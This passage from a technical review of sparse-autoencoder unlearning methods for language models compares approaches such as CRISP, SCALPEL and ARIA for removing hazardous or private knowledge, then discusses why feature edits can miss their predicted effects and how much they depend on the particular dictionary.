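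Concepts with clear, specific features, such as baseball, were easier to erase than uranium, which had none. Erasing concepts with more selected features tended to reduce MMLU performance more (a correlation of −0.64, from only eleven concepts). For Gemma, the edit takes about 5 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations, compared with 2.8 × 10¹⁵ for RMU, and additional concepts add almost no computation. The figure for the edit excludes training the SAEs, which takes far more computation but happens only once.

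**Fine-tuning against features.** Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, fine-tune the model so that the unwanted features stop firing on the target text. They choose features that are active more often and more strongly on that text than on harmless text from the same field. In slightly simplified form, the loss is

loss = λ₁·(activation of the chosen features on target text) + λ₂·‖h − h₀‖² on harmless text + λ₃·‖h − h₀‖² on sample sentences

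where h is the edited model's activation and h₀ the original's. The two penalties on changes protect neighbouring knowledge and fluent writing. Unlike CAFT, this changes what the model does with text it already knows about, and the SAE is no longer needed afterwards.

These are the results for hazardous biology. The first three columns of scores are accuracies in percent, and fluency is a language model's rating, from 0 to 2, of text on biological topics.

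| Model and method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | MMLU | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 68.3 | 76.8 | 61.2 | 1.24 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RMU | 34.5 | 67.8 | 59.5 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CRISP | 30.9 | 74.1 | 60.3 | 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B, original | 55.3 | 55.3 | 46.3 | 1.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B, RMU | 27.8 | 48.8 | 42.8 | 0.76 |
| Gemma-2-2B, CRISP | 29.7 | 54.5 | 46.3 | 0.92 |

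CRISP lowers accuracy on the hazardous questions to near chance. It lowers accuracy on ordinary biology by one to three points, compared with seven to nine for RMU. But it also reduced Llama's fluency by 38%, while MMLU accuracy hardly changed. An evaluation with only multiple-choice questions would have missed this loss of fluency, which was the largest side effect.

Ashuach and colleagues also combine their measures into one overall score, which is harder to trust. For cybersecurity in Gemma, the score falls from 52.6 to 49.0 after editing with CRISP, so by this measure the edit made the model worse. But the unedited Gemma answered only 34% of the cybersecurity questions correctly, so there was little knowledge to remove.

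**Narrow targets.** A request to remove one person's data is much more specific than a request to remove virology. *Neuralyzing the Trace* (Zehavi, Jourdan and Aïvodji, 2026) studies narrow requests using TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. The model has to forget some authors and remember others, although the texts about them look alike. Ordinary SAEs did badly. Their five most selective features for an author were on average only 1.9 times as active on that author as on other text, so removing those features did a lot of damage elsewhere.

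The training loss helps explain why. If concepts vary independently, the reconstruction loss is

loss = Σ Eⱼ·(1 − Cⱼ)

where Eⱼ is the average squared size of concept j's contribution and Cⱼ is the share of it that the SAE captures. In one layer of a small Qwen model, the three largest background components had 329 times the energy of the three largest components specific to the forgotten authors. At that ratio, capturing 1% more of the background lowers the loss by more than three times as much as capturing the whole of the target. A detail can matter a great deal for one answer and still be hardly worth a feature.

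Zehavi and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the SAE for giving similar features to different wordings of the same author's facts, and different features to text that the model should remember. The average selectivity of the top five features rose from 1.9 to 24.5. Subtracting the selected features at run time then gave a trade-off comparable to RMU's in three small models. Unlike an ordinary SAE, this dictionary requires labels. All the knowledge also remains in the weights, because the method only filters activations.

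**Blocking the answer.** SAE features can also be used to decide when to apply an edit. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a linear detector on SAE features to recognise when the model is dealing with a forbidden subject. When the detector fires, the paper's system, ARIA, replaces the response with "I don't know." ARIA does not ablate any features or change the model's weights.

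ARIA cut Gemma-3-1B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from about 32% to 0%, while its MMLU score fell by 1.4 points. A model that had forgotten the subject would guess and get about 25%, so 0% doesn't indicate more forgetting than the 25 to 27% reached by four methods that edit the weights. ARIA's advantage over those methods is its smaller loss on MMLU, where they lost between 2.5 and 13 points.

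Others can also detect the difference between a model that refuses to answer and one that never learned the facts. A statistical test on TOFU compares an edited Gemma with a version that never saw the invented authors. ARIA got a p-value of 0.01%, compared with 1.4 to 3.7% for the other methods, so its edited model was the easiest to tell apart from that version. ARIA did resist attacks well, as sampling 64 answers, rewording the prompts or training the model further recovered at most 0.25% accuracy. But the detector was running during all of these attacks, and someone with the weights could switch it off.

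In CAFT, PISCES, CRISP, SCALPEL (Zehavi and colleagues) and ARIA, a person supplies the concept or the documents to remove. Marks and colleagues did not edit the circuits they found from clustered text, so none of this work tests whether editing works on a circuit for a behaviour that nobody specified.

### Why an edit can miss its prediction

A circuit's node scores predict the effect of changing one node. An edit usually changes many, and their combined effect may not equal the sum of their individual effects. Suppose the metric is max(a, b), where nodes a and b both equal 1. Setting either node to 0 leaves the metric at 1, so each node's score is 0. Setting both to 0 lowers the metric to 0. The single-node scores are correct, but a circuit built from them would omit both nodes, and an edit based on that circuit would do nothing.

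If the metric is min(a, b), the scores instead overestimate the effect of removing both nodes. Removing either node takes the metric from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of −1. These effects sum to −2, but removing both nodes changes the metric by only −1. Scores can therefore underestimate the change when two nodes can replace each other and overestimate it when both are necessary.

Rescoring after each removal helps in some cases. With a = 1 and b = 0.9 in max(a, b), removing a lowers the metric by 0.1. Rescoring then gives b an effect of −0.9 instead of 0. Rescoring fails when a and b are equal, because removing either one alone has no effect. Testing every pair in the 86-node agreement circuit would take 3,655 runs per prompt, which is feasible in a small model, but testing every possible group would be infeasible.

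Redundant nodes are active before any edit, while in self-repair a later component becomes active only because an earlier one is missing. Suppose the metric is a + b, and b = 1 − a because a suppresses b. When a = 1, b is 0. Ablating a raises b to 1, so the metric doesn't change. An experimenter who looks only at the features active before the edit will miss b. The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are similar, since features for familiar names normally suppress them. Ablating those name features could cause a refusal, so an edit can introduce a behaviour as well as fail to remove one.

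The run-time formula subtracts features from the original activation, so it leaves the SAE's error in place, along with any information about the target that the error contains. Replacing the activation with the SAE's edited reconstruction would delete that information, but Zehavi and colleagues found that this harmed performance on other text even before they removed any features. The same problem arises when PISCES edits weights. Every reconstruction adds a small error, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues limit the number of neurons they edit.

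Fine-tuning against features may even move information into the SAE's error. CRISP's loss depends on the target features' activations, so training could lower it by changing how the model represents the same knowledge, into a form the SAE doesn't capture. This is only a possibility, but Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge may persist in other representations, and they leave open whether the edited model resists deliberate extraction.

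Editing features that mix concepts can cause side effects. Two of the features that CRISP selected in Gemma for hazardous biology were labelled as being about flowers and financial crises. The "flower" feature also fired on text about viral replication, and the "financial crisis" feature on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing these features on virology texts may be right, but ablating them everywhere could affect the model's writing about flowers and finance. CRISP reduces this risk by penalising changes on harmless text, which run-time ablation does not do.

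The detector in ARIA had a related fault. Li and colleagues traced some of its false alarms to a feature that responds to confident openings such as "The correct answer is". These openings were common in the cybersecurity examples but have nothing to do with cybersecurity. A person inspecting the feature could have noticed this and excluded the feature, which is an argument for keeping the human judgement that SHIFT relies on.

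An edit can also put the model in a state that it never reaches on its own. Most features are inactive most of the time, so zero is a normal value for a single feature. But a "plural noun" feature is less often zero when every other sign of a plural noun is present. Negative values are further from normal, because SAE activations are never negative. Such edits have real effects, but as with the negative multiples in the attribution-graph experiments, these effects are weaker evidence for the circuit.

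### Scores that predict interventions

Many methods choose features by how their activations vary with a behaviour, without testing what happens when the features change. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, show that such observations can't in general determine an edit's effect. In the simplest case, two features always have the same activation, and the output depends only on the second. The first then predicts the output perfectly, but changing it has no effect on the output.

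Two methods of predicting the effect of ablating a single feature were compared in GPT-2, two Gemma-2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. A linear probe estimates how much the output changes with the feature's activation across prompts. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate the effect of setting the feature to zero. Among ablations that had any effect, attribution patching predicted the sign of the effect correctly in 91 to 97% of cases, and the probe in 17 to 35%.

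The probe scored below the 50% expected from random guessing because it used only the last token of each prompt, where many features never fire. In those cases the probe predicts no change, which counts as a wrong answer. Averaging over positions fixed most of this problem, but the probes still overestimated the effects, so the gradient's advantage isn't due only to the probe's use of the last token.

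A feature's rank can be a misleading guide to the effect of ablating it. In one example, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the feature ranked highest by a statistical importance test barely changed this probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd, a much smaller edit, raised it to 0.403. The gradient predicted both results. Guo and colleagues picked the example afterwards to illustrate their point, but the broader results agree with it. On every task and model tested, sets of up to ten features chosen by gradient had larger average effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation or probe coefficient. They also outperformed sets chosen by the importance test in three of the four models.

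Gradients are only local estimates of a feature's effect. When Guo and colleagues added a feature at its maximum observed strength, the gradient predicted the direction of the effect for nearly all features. At five times that strength, the estimate was off by more than half its size for most features. Edits that clamp features to large negative values may well fall in the range where the estimate fails.

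This supports using feature circuits, whose node scores already come from gradients, and is a reason for caution about CRISP and SCALPEL, which select features by comparing activations on different texts. But a feature with a large effect on the target behaviour can affect everything else just as much. A better selection rule would score each feature's effect both on the target behaviour and on text where the model's output should stay the same.

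### Dependence on the dictionary

A list of features to remove refers to one particular SAE. Two SAEs trained from different random seeds often share fewer than half their features, so the same edit may not be available in another SAE. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) measured this in the vision encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP, which turn images into vectors, not in language models. Li used five SAEs for each combination of encoder, layer and dictionary size.

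Li paired each sampled feature with the one in another SAE that best matched its direction, ablated each separately, and compared the two changes in the encoder's output. The ablation counted as carrying over if

‖change₂ − change₁‖² ≤ 0.25·‖change₁‖²

which means that the difference between the changes was at most half the length of the original change. Depending on the setting, 12%, 41% or 70% of pairs passed. None passed when the directions of the second SAE were random, so the successes weren't due to a lenient test.

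The lowest figure came from a middle layer of DINOv2 and the highest from a late layer with a smaller dictionary. Doubling the number of features in that late layer's dictionary gave 41%. Individual features were less reproducible in the larger dictionary in this comparison, although a larger dictionary may describe finer distinctions.

Similar directions aren't enough, because two features can point the same way and fire on different parts of an image. Li's formula for the mismatch between what two features contribute at the edited layer is

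mismatch = 1 + r² − 2·r·c·ρ

where c is the cosine between their directions, ρ the cosine between their activations across the images, and r the ratio of their overall strengths. With r = 1 and c = 0.95, features whose activations agree at ρ = 0.95 have a mismatch of about 0.2. At ρ = 0.8 it is 0.48, well above the limit of 0.25. This check doesn't require running the later layers, and it predicted the outcome of the full test wrongly for at most 34 of 2,560 pairs per setting. It would be just as easy to compute for language models.

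Li tested whether several features in the second SAE could replace one in the first. Combinations of up to eight features, and weighted sums of all of them, worked in few of the cases where single matches had failed. In the best setting, the number of successes rose from 1,790 with single matches to at most 1,852. However, these tests concern the removal of individual features. Two people using SHIFT with different dictionaries might choose different features for gender that together remove the same information, and matching the features one by one would not reveal this.
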